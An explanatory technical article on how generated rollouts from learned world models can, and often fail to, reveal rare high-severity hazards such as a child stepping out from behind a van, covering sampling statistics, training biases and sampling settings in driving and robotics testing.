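# Rare hazards and simulated futures: what sampled rollouts from generative models can show about tail risk

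## Learned simulators, rollouts and tail risk: the basic ideas

A world model is a computer model that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next. It takes in the present situation, and usually the actions of an agent such as a car or a robot, and generates video, other sensor data or the positions of objects. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, traces the idea in its present form to a system that Ha and Schmidhuber published in 2018. Newer models generate playable games, street scenes and robot workbenches. A rollout is one simulated future, generated step by step from a starting situation.

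Developers increasingly use rollouts to test policies. A policy is the part of a car or robot that chooses actions from observations. The tester runs the policy inside the world model and looks at what follows. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes how world models, once used to generate plausible futures, are now also used to judge whether a policy succeeded or stayed safe. This is awkward for safety work because the events that matter most are rare, and a world model mostly generates common ones.

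### Why testers want simulated hazards

Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h towards a van parked at the kerb. The van is tall enough to hide anyone behind it, and a child may step out.

Safety testers already stage something like this. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine, described a child stepping out from behind a parked car as one of the first pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. The child is a dummy, and Euro NCAP's protocol for frontal collisions specifies an articulated target. The software maker MathWorks still lists the obstructed-child crossing among Euro NCAP's 2026 scenarios. Track tests with a dummy give repeatable measurements, but they cover only a few layouts and can't be repeated with real children on real streets.

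Robotics has the same difficulty. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark of how robots respond to dangerous instructions, included trials on a real robot arm, with an unlit cigarette, an unplugged power strip and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) says that systematic tests in which robots may harm people are neither ethical nor legal, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes real-world safety testing as "unsafe by definition". Waiting for hazards to occur is also slow, which is one of the reasons the robotaxi company Waymo gives for its own world model.

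Generated hazards can reveal real faults in a robot's policy. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers edited images of a robot's workspace to add dangerous details, then generated video of the policy at work. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. The rollouts can't show how often a hand lies next to a block, because the researchers put the hand there.

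Video also suits human review. An engineer can watch the car approach the van and judge whether it slowed early enough, without first writing a rule for "early enough".

### How a world model generates a future

Wang and colleagues write a world model as a mapping

T : S × A → Π(S)

where S is the set of possible states, A the set of possible actions, and Π(S) the set of probability distributions over states. For a given state and action, then, the model supplies a whole spread of possible next states, each with some probability. To make a rollout, the program draws one of them at random, treats it as the new present, and draws again.

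*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), for example, describes a current driving model that starts from one camera image, a line of text about weather and lighting, and a schematic map with lane lines and boxes for other road users. The policy sends its planned path to the model. The single-camera version of the model then generates the next eight frames, a little over a quarter of a second of video, and returns them to the policy, which plans again. Fifteen rounds produce four seconds of video, about enough for the car to reach the van and pass it.

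Autoregressive generation means producing a sequence piece by piece, each piece conditioned on the ones before. The probability of a whole video of T pieces is then a product of conditional probabilities:

p(x¹, …, xᵀ) = p(x¹) · p(x² | x¹) · … · p(xᵀ | x¹, …, xᵀ⁻¹)

In some systems the pieces are tokens, discrete codes that stand for bits of the picture, and the program picks each one much as a language model picks the next word. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the driving model GAIA-1 as an early example. Working in order allows a new action to be added at every step. But although ordinary training uses clean recorded frames, in a rollout the model soon runs on frames it has generated, so a small error in one becomes part of the input for the next.

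Diffusion starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. To train such a model, engineers mix a real video x with noise ε,

x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

where t runs from 0 (the clean video) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns to predict the difference ε − x. To generate, the program begins at pure noise and follows those predictions back towards a clean video. Different starting noise gives a different video, so with everything else fixed, the noise can decide whether the child appears. Many diffusion models produce a whole clip at once, with early frames adjusted to fit later ones. That helps consistency, but it leaves no point at which a driving policy could intervene: the clip already contains the child, or doesn't, before the policy has decided whether to brake.

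Models increasingly combine the two methods. OmniDreams generates chunks of video in order, and makes each chunk by diffusion in two denoising steps. It takes the paths of other road users as input, in the form of moving boxes set in advance, for example from a recorded drive. Whether a child steps out therefore depends largely on whoever supplied the boxes, while the video model generates her appearance. In the van example, we instead assume that the model generates people's behaviour as well as their appearance.

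### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the policy plans a path from a fixed recording of human driving, and the tester compares the plan with what the driver did. The next frame comes from the recording regardless of the plan. Zeng and Dong (2026) point out in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that the car therefore never faces the consequences of its errors, so the test misses small drifts that would add up on the road. They cite Think2Drive, a driving system whose developers reported that models with similar open-loop errors had success rates from 20% to 100% when driving interactively.

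A closed loop is a simulation in which the policy's actions change what comes next. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes one in which the driving policy Alpamayo 1.5 predicts a path from generated camera views, the world model generates new views along that path, and the cycle repeats. A policy that fails to slow for the van now reaches it sooner and has less room if the child appears. Safety questions need this kind of test, but it is harder to trust because the policy and world model both move away from anything in the recording as the rollout goes on.

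Chunk size also matters, because in OmniDreams the car's behaviour has to be fixed at the start of each chunk. At 30 km/h the car travels about two metres during an eight-frame chunk and more than four metres during a sixteen-frame chunk in the four-camera version, a distance that could determine whether it hits a nearby child.

### Why likely continuations dominate

A sampler returns events in proportion to the probability the model gives them. Suppose the possible events in the four seconds after the van comes into view have the following invented probabilities.

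| What happens near the van | Probability | Expected in 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appears | 0.97 | 970 |
| An adult appears and waits | 0.02 | 20 |
| A van door opens | 0.0099 | 9.9 |
| A child steps out | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

If the model has these probabilities exactly right, most sets of 1,000 rollouts will contain no child. Spread over fifteen chunks of video, the child's chance of appearing in any one chunk is about 1 in 150,000, so nearly every draw is an ordinary continuation. The sampler is working correctly, since one that produced a child in every tenth rollout would greatly overstate how often a child appears on this street. Wang and colleagues call world models "conditional-distribution samplers", as opposed to solvers of physical laws, and a sampler has no built-in bias toward dangerous outcomes.

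The base distribution gives the probabilities of situations and futures in ordinary operation, before anyone steers the sampling. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) calls nearly the same thing the "nominal trajectory distribution" and uses it to define the probability of failure. Each complete history τ gets a score f(τ), based for instance on how close the car came to the child. A history counts as a failure when its score passes a threshold γ, and the failure probability μ is the total probability of all such histories. If the policy fails to stop in one out of ten cases where the child steps out, μ for this scene is 1 in 100,000.

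That figure is per pass. To get a figure per mile, we also need to know how often the car drives past vans like this one, which we can't estimate from rollouts that all begin at the van. The base distribution also includes the starting situations.

### Tail risk

Risk here means probability times severity. If clipping the van's mirror has a severity of 1 and a probability of 1 in 1,000 passes, its risk is 0.001. If hitting the child has a severity of 10,000 and a probability of 1 in 100,000 passes, its risk is 0.1, which is 100 times higher even though the event is 100 times rarer. Tail risk is the risk from events with very low probability and high severity. The result depends on the severity numbers, which somebody has to choose.

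Severity also varies within one type of event. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a 9-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child, who reported minor injuries, had crossed between stopped vehicles while the car was travelling at 17 mph. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph, after hard braking. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph. A plain count of collisions would give this one the same weight as a collision without braking, which is a good reason to report results by severity, as *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* recommends.

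NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The seconds before the child was visible matter to that question as much as the braking does, and a rollout that starts when the child is already in the road would leave out those seconds.

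### Three ways a hazard goes missing

Suppose a tester generates a set of van rollouts and finds no child stepping out in any of them. The number of such events the tester should expect to notice is

N × q × d

where N is the number of rollouts, q the probability that the model gives the event (as the tester actually runs it, sampling settings included), and d the share of generated events that the review catches. With 50,000 rollouts, the correct probability of 1 in 10,000 and a review that catches 80%, the tester should notice about four.

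The model may give the child too little probability. If q is 1 in 1,000,000, the expected number falls from four to 0.04. One likely cause is survivorship bias, because almost all the dangerous situations in driving records ended safely. Another is that the model has learned how streets respond to the actions human drivers took. As Oefinger and colleagues argue, its predictions therefore lack supporting data when the policy does something those drivers rarely did, such as passing the van far too fast. The remedy is to improve the model with better data and different training, and to check its probabilities against real records.

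Alternatively, the tester may have drawn too few samples. With a correct model but only 500 rollouts, the expected number is again 0.04, and the chance that the set contains even one child is about 4%. The tester then needs more rollouts, or a sampling method that produces the event more often and corrects for the higher frequency.

Reviewers can also miss a child who does appear in a rollout. Fifty thousand four-second rollouts make more than 55 hours of video. If reviewers watch one clip in a hundred and catch 80% of what those clips contain, the expected number of sightings is again 0.04. A conventional simulator would log a collision as an event. But among 163 papers that present working world models, Wang and colleagues found only six with an interface for querying the state of objects or physical parameters during a run. So a person or a program usually has to judge the video. Baraldi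 and colleagues used automatic scoring but still consider human annotation the most reliable method.

Even a careful reviewer may discard a clip that shows a hazard, mistaking the hazard for a video glitch. Baraldi and colleagues illustrate one such glitch, in which a car abruptly appears from behind a truck and breaks the video's consistency. A child who suddenly appears from behind a van can look much the same, and a reviewer who has seen a hundred glitches may dismiss her as another. It helps to use output that includes object positions, check for collisions automatically, and mix in test clips with known hazards to measure how many the reviewers catch.

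In each case, the tester sees no children in the rollouts. Drawing more rollouts helps if there were too few samples. If the model's probability is a hundred times too low, a hundred times as many rollouts will eventually show some children, but the tester who counts them will conclude that the event is a hundred times rarer than it is. If the reviewers have a fixed number of hours, extra rollouts don't help, because the reviewers can still watch only the same number of clips.

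## How many ordinary rollouts it takes to see a rare event

We assume for now that the simulator is perfect, so every event near the van occurs in rollouts as often as on the real street. A tester who finds no child has then either drawn too few rollouts or missed the child in review. The simplest way to estimate the event's probability is naive Monte Carlo, in which the tester draws N ordinary rollouts, counts those that contain the event, and divides by N.

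### What a clean set of rollouts rules out

If the event has probability p in each rollout, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that all N of them miss it is

(1 − p)^N

If the child appears in 1 in 10,000 rollouts, the chance of seeing no child is 90% after 1,000 rollouts, 37% after 10,000 and 5% after 30,000. The chance is still 37% at 10,000 even though a set of that size contains one child on average.

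The tester doesn't know p, and has to reason backwards from the empty set. The usual way is to ask how large p could be before an empty set became surprising, counting a 5% chance as surprising. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/N when N independent runs are all clean. If p were above the bound, all N runs would be clean less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that p lies below the bound, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. If one rollout contains the event, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and if two do, to about 6.3/N.

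The bound holds only for situations sampled the same way as those in the test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies language models that write a game's rules as a program. Developers accept the program if it matches the real game on N random play-throughs, and the chance of missing a rare rule is again (1 − p)^N. One faulty program passed 2,000 random play-throughs with no mismatch in 8,156 checks, then lost every game. The fault lay in a position that random play almost never reaches but competent play always does, and replacing a single random play-through with one by a competent player exposed it. Similarly, clean rollouts of a car passing the van at 30 km/h give no bound for a car passing it at 50 km/h.

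### Measuring a rate takes more runs than bounding it

A tester may want to know how often the child appears, and not just that she appears less often than some limit. The number of events in N independent rollouts has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). Dividing by N gives an estimate of p whose standard deviation, as a fraction of p itself, is

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

Np is the expected number of events, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many events the tester gets to see.

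| Expected events | Typical relative error | Rollouts at p = 1 in 10,000 | Rollouts at p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | 50% | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 25 | 20% | 250,000 | 25 million |
| 100 | 10% | 1 million | 100 million |

Three million rollouts without the event would be enough to put an upper limit of one in a million on its rate. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes 100 million rollouts, or nearly 13 years of video if each lasts four seconds.

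Robots give a less extreme case. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, tested a four-legged robot on bumpy ground in a physics simulator. It failed, for instance by falling or getting stuck, in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts. At that rate, it takes roughly 2,800 rollouts on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred. Further training lowered the rate to about 2.4 in 10,000, and adjusting when a specially trained backup policy takes over lowered it to about 1.5. Seeing a hundred failures would then take some 680,000 rollouts, so ordinary sampling needs more rollouts as the policy improves. The researchers needed far fewer because they used importance sampling, which samples failures more often than they would normally occur and then corrects the estimate for the difference.

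Experiments with physical robots allow far fewer trials. The same team ran 50 trials of a robot arm picking up a banana. With ordinary sampling, the original policy's 11% failure rate would have produced five or six failures, for a relative error of about 40%.

### From rollouts to road miles

The same arithmetic applies to real driving, with miles in place of rollouts. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (RAND, 2016) puts the US rate at about one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. At 30 mph that is 10 million hours of driving, which would take about 1,140 years to watch without a break. Nobody has to watch a real fleet's driving to find the fatal crashes, because people report them, but generated video often comes with no such report.

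Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report of 2016, made the calculation well known to regulators and developers. They wrote it in terms of reliability R, the probability of getting through a mile without a failure, and confidence C:

C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, n comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, again at 95% confidence, would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety by test-driving before release.

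This mileage is now attainable. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March, and the company was citing 270 million by September. In late October the head of its parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla passed 10 million in December, though Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the figure may include supervised driving. However, Waymo accumulated much of its mileage while carrying passengers, so this evidence came after release and doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock.

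The rule of three doesn't apply directly to Waymo's record, because that record includes some serious crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That works out to about 58 expected crashes and about three actual ones. A rate estimated from three events is imprecise, but even at the upper end of a 95% interval, just under nine crashes, the reduction would be about 85%, if we take the human benchmark as exact. That is good evidence of fewer serious crashes on the roads Waymo used. The evidence would be much weaker for deaths alone, since only about three would be expected in 300 million miles at the average US rate.

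The rate of ordinary crashes is easier to estimate. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, which gives the estimated rate a relative error of about 12%.

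A large total can still leave particular situations nearly untested. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that Waymo's safety data came only from pre-mapped urban roads. Suppose one mile in a thousand ran through a freeway construction zone. Then 300 million miles would include 300,000 such miles, and even if no failures occurred on them, the record could not rule out a rate of one failure every 100,000 miles. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones.

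### Correlated rollouts and a changing policy

Simulated rollouts can easily fail to be independent. A tester might start a hundred rollouts from each of a thousand recorded scenes and count them as 100,000 independent runs. If the scene alone determines whether a child is behind the van, either all hundred rollouts from that scene contain her or none do. The tester then has only 1,000 independent runs, so the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 100,000.

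Usually the dependence is only partial. He and colleagues use a standard formula for the average of N quantities with equal variance and an average correlation ρ between pairs: the variance of the average is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of a single one. They apply it to training examples, but it holds for rollouts too. The correlated set is then worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent runs. For 1,000 rollouts from one scene and a correlation of just 0.01, that is 91, and no amount of further sampling from the scene can take it past 100. Using 91 in the rule of three gives only a rough bound, but using 1,000 would be badly wrong. The remedy is to sample more scenes.

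The bound also applies to only one version of the policy. Lorenzo Strigini, in a mailing-list message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), says the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's totals grew by about 80 million miles from the end of March to late October, or 11 million a month. If a monthly update made all earlier miles irrelevant, a month without a death would give a bound of about 26 deaths per 100 million miles, some 24 times the human rate. Discarding all the earlier miles is too strict, because successive versions of a driving policy have much in common, but how much to count them is an engineering judgement that can't be derived from the formula.

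Simulation has an advantage here, because the tester can run the whole set again for every new version. But if the developer fixes failures and repeats the same rollouts, with the same starting noise, until none fail, the developer has fitted the policy to those rollouts, and the clean result gives no bound on the failure probability. Fresh rollouts for each version avoid this problem, but one version can still pass by chance. If 14 successive versions each have a failure probability of exactly 3/N, each has a 5% chance of a clean set, and the chance that at least one gets it is about half. Reporting only the clean set overstates the evidence, so the developer should also report the number of attempts.

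### False alarms and misses

So far every event in the rollouts has counted as seen. Let d again be the share of real hazards that the review catches, and let f be the share of harmless rollouts that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged rollout really contains a hazard is

pd / (pd + f(1 − p))

If a hazard occurs in one in a million rollouts, and a reviewer catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of the other rollouts, a million rollouts will produce on average one real flag and about 10,000 false ones. Counting every flag as an event would put the hazard's probability at about 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

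A second review of the flagged clips can remove most of the false alarms. Watching ten thousand four-second clips takes about 11 hours, which is feasible. If the second reviewer also has a 1% false-alarm rate, about 100 false flags remain, and a third reviewer with the same rate would leave about one. These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which may not hold, because a smear of pixels that looks like a child to the first reviewer may well look like one to the others.

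If a reviewer who can miss hazards finds none, the rule of three limits only p × d, the probability that a hazard occurs and the reviewer catches it. The bound on p itself is therefore 3/(Nd), or 3.75/N for a reviewer who catches 80% of hazards. The tester can estimate d by planting clips with known hazards, but this takes many clips. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted hazards could still be missing 14% of such hazards, and one who catches all 100 could be missing 3%. The reviewer may also do worse on hazards that nobody thought to plant.

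### Choosing which rollouts a person sees

People can watch so little that it makes sense to let a program choose what they watch. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI "Critic" that searches for bad driving in the millions of miles Waymo's cars cover each week, and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

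Ranking rollouts with a risk score can greatly increase the chance of finding a rare event. If one of a million rollouts contains a child and a reviewer has time for 1,000 clips, a little over an hour of video, a random selection has a 0.1% chance of including the child. If a risk score puts hazardous clips in the top 1,000 nine times out of ten, reviewing those clips raises the chance to 90%. The gain depends entirely on that nine-in-ten rate, which the tester has to establish for the kind of hazard in question.

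A related method addresses a planner in a moving car, which has time to consider only a few predicted futures. If those few happen to be harmless, it will underestimate the danger. Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022), in *RAP*, trained a predictor to produce dangerous futures more often than they occur. They measured risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes. At a setting of σ = 0.95, for example, it is the average over the worst 5%. Training looks for an altered distribution q for which

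average cost under q = CVaR under the original distribution

and keeps q as close to the original as it can. Training thus does the heavy sampling in advance, and on the road a plain average over a few futures gives the risk.

In a simple simulation with one pedestrian, a conventional planner that estimated the tail from ordinary predictions chose markedly riskier paths when it had fewer than 16 samples. The planner with the altered predictor did well with any number of samples. When pedestrians were 25% slower than in training, the planner with the altered predictor had a danger score of 0.34 with one sample, against 0.46 for the conventional planner (lower is better). With 64 samples, the scores were 0.34 and 0.37, so most of the benefit came from needing fewer samples. However, the simulation didn't test very rare events, because the pedestrian was equally likely to walk slowly or quickly.

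For the van, σ = 0.95 would be far too low. The child appears in one pass in 10,000, so even among the worst 5% of passes she appears in only one in 500. For her to appear in most of the worst passes, σ would have to be about 0.9999. Nishimura and colleagues warn that their predictor may still underestimate risk when σ is close to 1, and may not suit extremely unlikely catastrophic events. The predictor also learns what is dangerous from ordinary samples, so a hazard absent from those samples can't influence it.

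Whether a future is dangerous also depends on the car's own plan. In tests on recorded traffic, the predictor had to predict where the car was going. In one case it generated futures that would have been dangerous if the car had gone straight ahead, but the car didn't. Similarly, a score trained on last month's policy can send reviewers to the wrong clips for this month's policy.

A high score is not a probability either. He and colleagues trained their risk model on data in which they had changed the balance of failures and successes, and they treat its output only as a ranking. The number of hazards confirmed among the top-ranked clips is a minimum for the whole set. To estimate how many the ranking missed, the tester has to sample the rejected clips, where the rule of three applies again. If the tester watches 3,000 of the 999,000 rejected clips and finds no hazards, this shows only that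 fewer than about one in 1,000 contains a hazard, so nearly a thousand hazardous clips could remain.

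## Why a learned simulator gives rare hazards too little probability

We now drop the assumption that the simulator is perfect. An actual world model learns its probabilities from recordings, and a hazard can lose probability at several stages, from recording the driving to generating the rollout. More recordings of ordinary driving reduce only some of these losses, so it matters which one a tester is dealing with.

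### Hazards missing from the data

The chance that none of n independent training examples contains an event of probability p is (1 − p)^n, as it was for rollouts. For small p, this is nearly e^(−np). The public driving dataset nuScenes has 700 training scenes. If a child steps out from behind a vehicle in 1 scene in 10,000, the chance that nuScenes contains no such training scene is e^(−0.07), or about 93%.

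There are also many kinds of hazard. Suppose there are 1,000, each occurring in one clip in a million, so that one clip in 1,000 contains a hazard. A fleet records 100,000 clips for training. Each kind has a chance of e^(−0.1), about 90%, of not appearing in them, so roughly 905 of the 1,000 kinds are missing. About nine in ten of the hazards the cars meet next will be of a kind that isn't in the training data.

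The fleet's operator doesn't have a list of the 1,000 kinds, but can still estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

probability of all unseen kinds ≈ n₁/n

where n₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in n examples. To see why, take one clip out of the collection and ask whether the remaining clips include its kind. They don't if that clip was the only one, so n₁/n is the share of clips that are new relative to all the others. In the example about 90 kinds turn up exactly once, which gives 90/100,000, or 0.09%. The true figure is 905 kinds at one in a million each, also 0.09%. The estimate can't tell the operator which hazards are missing or how severe they are. It also depends on how finely somebody sorts the clips into kinds, and it assumes independent clips, which clips from the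 same drive are not.

The absence of some hazards from the training data doesn't by itself make hazards too rare overall. A model that copied the training frequencies exactly would give most individual hazards probability zero, but it would still generate a hazard in about one clip in 1,000, because the 95 or so kinds that happened to be recorded would each appear at least ten times too often. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities afterwards, can't recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent at all.

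### Recordings in which danger ends well

An overall shortage of hazards in the training data can come from survivorship bias, which means that almost none of the recorded dangers ended badly. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) attributes this to the drivers and safety operators who collect the data, because they resolve most conflicts before they escalate. The bias affects what the model learns about both how often danger occurs and how it ends.

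Suppose a child steps out in 100 recordings of cars passing a van, and the driver stops in time in 99 of them, often because the driver had already slowed down. The model learns that a child in the road is followed by a stop. Even for a policy that passes the van at 50 km/h without slowing, the nearest examples in the data end well. Recording a hundred times as much driving would give 10,000 such passes with 9,900 safe endings, which is the same proportion. The effect can be large. Two existing driving models generated a collision for only about a tenth of the clips that began half a second before a real collision.

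Robot data goes through an additional filter, since the people who assemble it often throw out failed attempts. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, a benchmark for robot world models, suggest that a model trained on such data behaves roughly as follows:

p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) · p_residual(v | o, a)

Here v is the generated video, o is the first image, and a is the robot's actions. The prior term depends only on the scene and favours videos that look like a typical success in that scene. The residual term represents what the actions add, and it is weak.

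When a cup is next to an open gripper, the odds might be 19 to 1 that the video ends with the cup lifted. Suppose the commanded action is to let go too early, and the residual term favours failure by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 19 to 4 in favour of success, so the model still generates a success 83% of the time. To generate a failure 95% of the time, it would need a residual term that favours failure by 361 to 1. The formula is a hypothesis about what the models do. Yang and colleagues did not observe it inside them, but it fits their finding that optimism bias is widespread among current systems.

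The obvious remedy is to add failures to the training data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* combines nuScenes with dashcam videos of real accidents, so that about 40% of the distinct training clips show a crash. This teaches the model what crashes look like and how they develop, but it also makes crashes far more common in the data than in real driving. Ma and colleagues note that oversampling rare events requires recalibrating the probabilities afterwards.

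### A loss that hardly registers the child

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the recordings. The usual loss for a video diffusion model averages squared errors over the whole picture. In a clip of 25 frames at 512 by 320 pixels, a child 20 pixels wide and 50 high who is visible for the last five frames takes up 0.12% of the clip. If one clip in 10,000 contains such a child, these children make up about one part in eight million of what the loss averages over, and nearly all the rest is road surface, sky and parked cars.

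The researchers behind *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* therefore gave more weight to the parts of the picture that road users occupy:

weight = 1 + q · A

A is large where a box marks a road user and near zero elsewhere, and q is 1 when boxes are available and 0 when they aren't. Every part of the picture keeps a weight of at least 1, so the model still learns to draw the background. The researchers then prescribed paths for vehicles and pedestrians and compared models trained with and without the extra weight. The weighted model placed road users more accurately, and the improvement was bigger for pedestrians, who take up less of the picture. This supports the idea that the ordinary loss neglects small road users. The comparison doesn't measure how much the ordinary loss lowers the frequency of hazards, because the researchers chose the paths.

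A loss based on probability has a similar weakness. If the true probability of the child is p and the model gives her q, the average loss per clip rises by

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p at 1 in 10,000 and q at 1 in a million, the loss increases by about 0.00036. A slightly better prediction of moving leaves could easily outweigh that increase. The model would give the child a probability 100 times too low, and the training curve would barely change. Ma and colleagues call this general problem a "likelihood-risk mismatch".

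Squared error also lowers the peaks predicted by models that give a single prediction instead of a sample. The prediction with the lowest expected error is an average of the possible futures, which has lower peaks than the futures themselves. Weather forecasters call one form of this the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place has one error where it predicted rain and another where the rain fell, while a forecast with no storm has an error only where the rain fell.

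FuXi, a learned weather model, underpredicted the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, when about 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours. It predicted a peak of around 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*). The storm was equally rare in the training data both times, so most of the five-day shortfall must have come from smoothing. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found that many heat forecasts across six learned models were also too smooth to capture the peaks, even where the models did well on standard scores.

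Diffusion models are one remedy, because they draw a sample instead of outputting the average. They are still trained with squared error, though, so small regions still get too little weight.

### Sampling settings that trim what is left

Even when a model's probabilities are correct, sampling from it can produce too few hazards. Developers often choose sampling settings that favour typical outputs, which tend to look cleaner.

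Where a model picks discrete tokens, the main setting is temperature. At temperature T, the program raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When T is below 1, rarer events lose a larger share of their probability. If a single draw decided among the four events in the earlier table for the van, setting T to 0.8 would reduce the adult's probability from 2% to 0.8% and the child's from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

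Truncation sets the probability of unlikely options to zero. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, say 99%, and discards the rest. The empty street and the waiting adult already make up 99%, so the van door and the child both drop to zero. Running more rollouts or reweighting them afterwards can't bring the child back. In a real model the choice is spread over many tokens, so a child can still appear if each token that depicts her is likely enough, given the tokens before it, to be kept. That includes the first one, which might show a shoe beside the bumper.

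Diffusion models have a different control. Guidance means changing a generative model's sampling steps so that its outputs score higher on a chosen objective or condition. In the common version, classifier-free guidance, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with a condition c such as a text prompt and once without it. The program combines the two:

ε̂ = ε(x_t) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)]

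With w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. With a larger w, the program moves further in whatever direction the prompt points. The outputs then follow, approximately, a distribution proportional to

p(x | c) · [p(x | c)/p(x)]^(w − 1)

Suppose the prompt describes a quiet street, where a child steps out in 1 in 10,000 clips, compared with 1 in 2,000 across all the training video. The ratio in brackets is then one fifth. At w = 3 the program squares this ratio, which makes the event 25 times rarer, at 1 in 250,000. If the prompt instead mentions a school, where a child is five times more likely than average to step out, the same setting makes the event about 25 times too common. Guidance can therefore distort a frequency in either direction, and the videos look equally convincing in both cases.

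Speed adds a further loss. A closed-loop simulator has to generate quickly, and OmniDreams makes do with two denoising steps per chunk. Developers often reach such low numbers by distillation, in which they train a fast student model to imitate a slower teacher. Some distillation methods minimise the average, over the student's own outputs, of

ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

If the student never generates the child, this average rises by only about 0.0001, because none of the averaged clips contain her. If the loss were instead averaged over the teacher's outputs, with the ratio inverted, it would be infinite for such a student.

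Testers can measure all these effects on an event that is common enough to count. With the correct settings, 5,000 van rollouts should include about 100 waiting adults. At T = 0.8 they would include about 40, a difference that is easy to detect, and the child's probability would fall by an even larger factor. To estimate frequencies from a world model, testers should turn off truncation and set T and w to 1. The video will look worse, and the extra glitches will cause more false alarms in review.

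### Gaussian noise and heavy tails

Some hazards are extreme values of an ordinary quantity, such as wind speed, rainfall or the speed of an oncoming car. A quantity has a heavy tail when the probability of a value falls slowly as the value becomes more extreme. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) defines X as heavy-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every λ above zero. Gaussian noise, the usual starting point for a generative model, has a light tail.

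A function T is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that

|T(a) − T(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|

for all a and b. In other words, its steepness has a limit. Jaini and colleagues proved that a Lipschitz function of light-tailed noise always has a light-tailed output. The reasoning is short. If T(0) is 0 and L is 10, an output above 50 needs noise more than five standard deviations from zero, which has a chance of about 1 in 1.7 million. An output above 100 needs ten standard deviations, with a chance of about 10⁻²³. In a heavy-tailed distribution where the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x², going from 50 to 100 only cuts the chance to a quarter.

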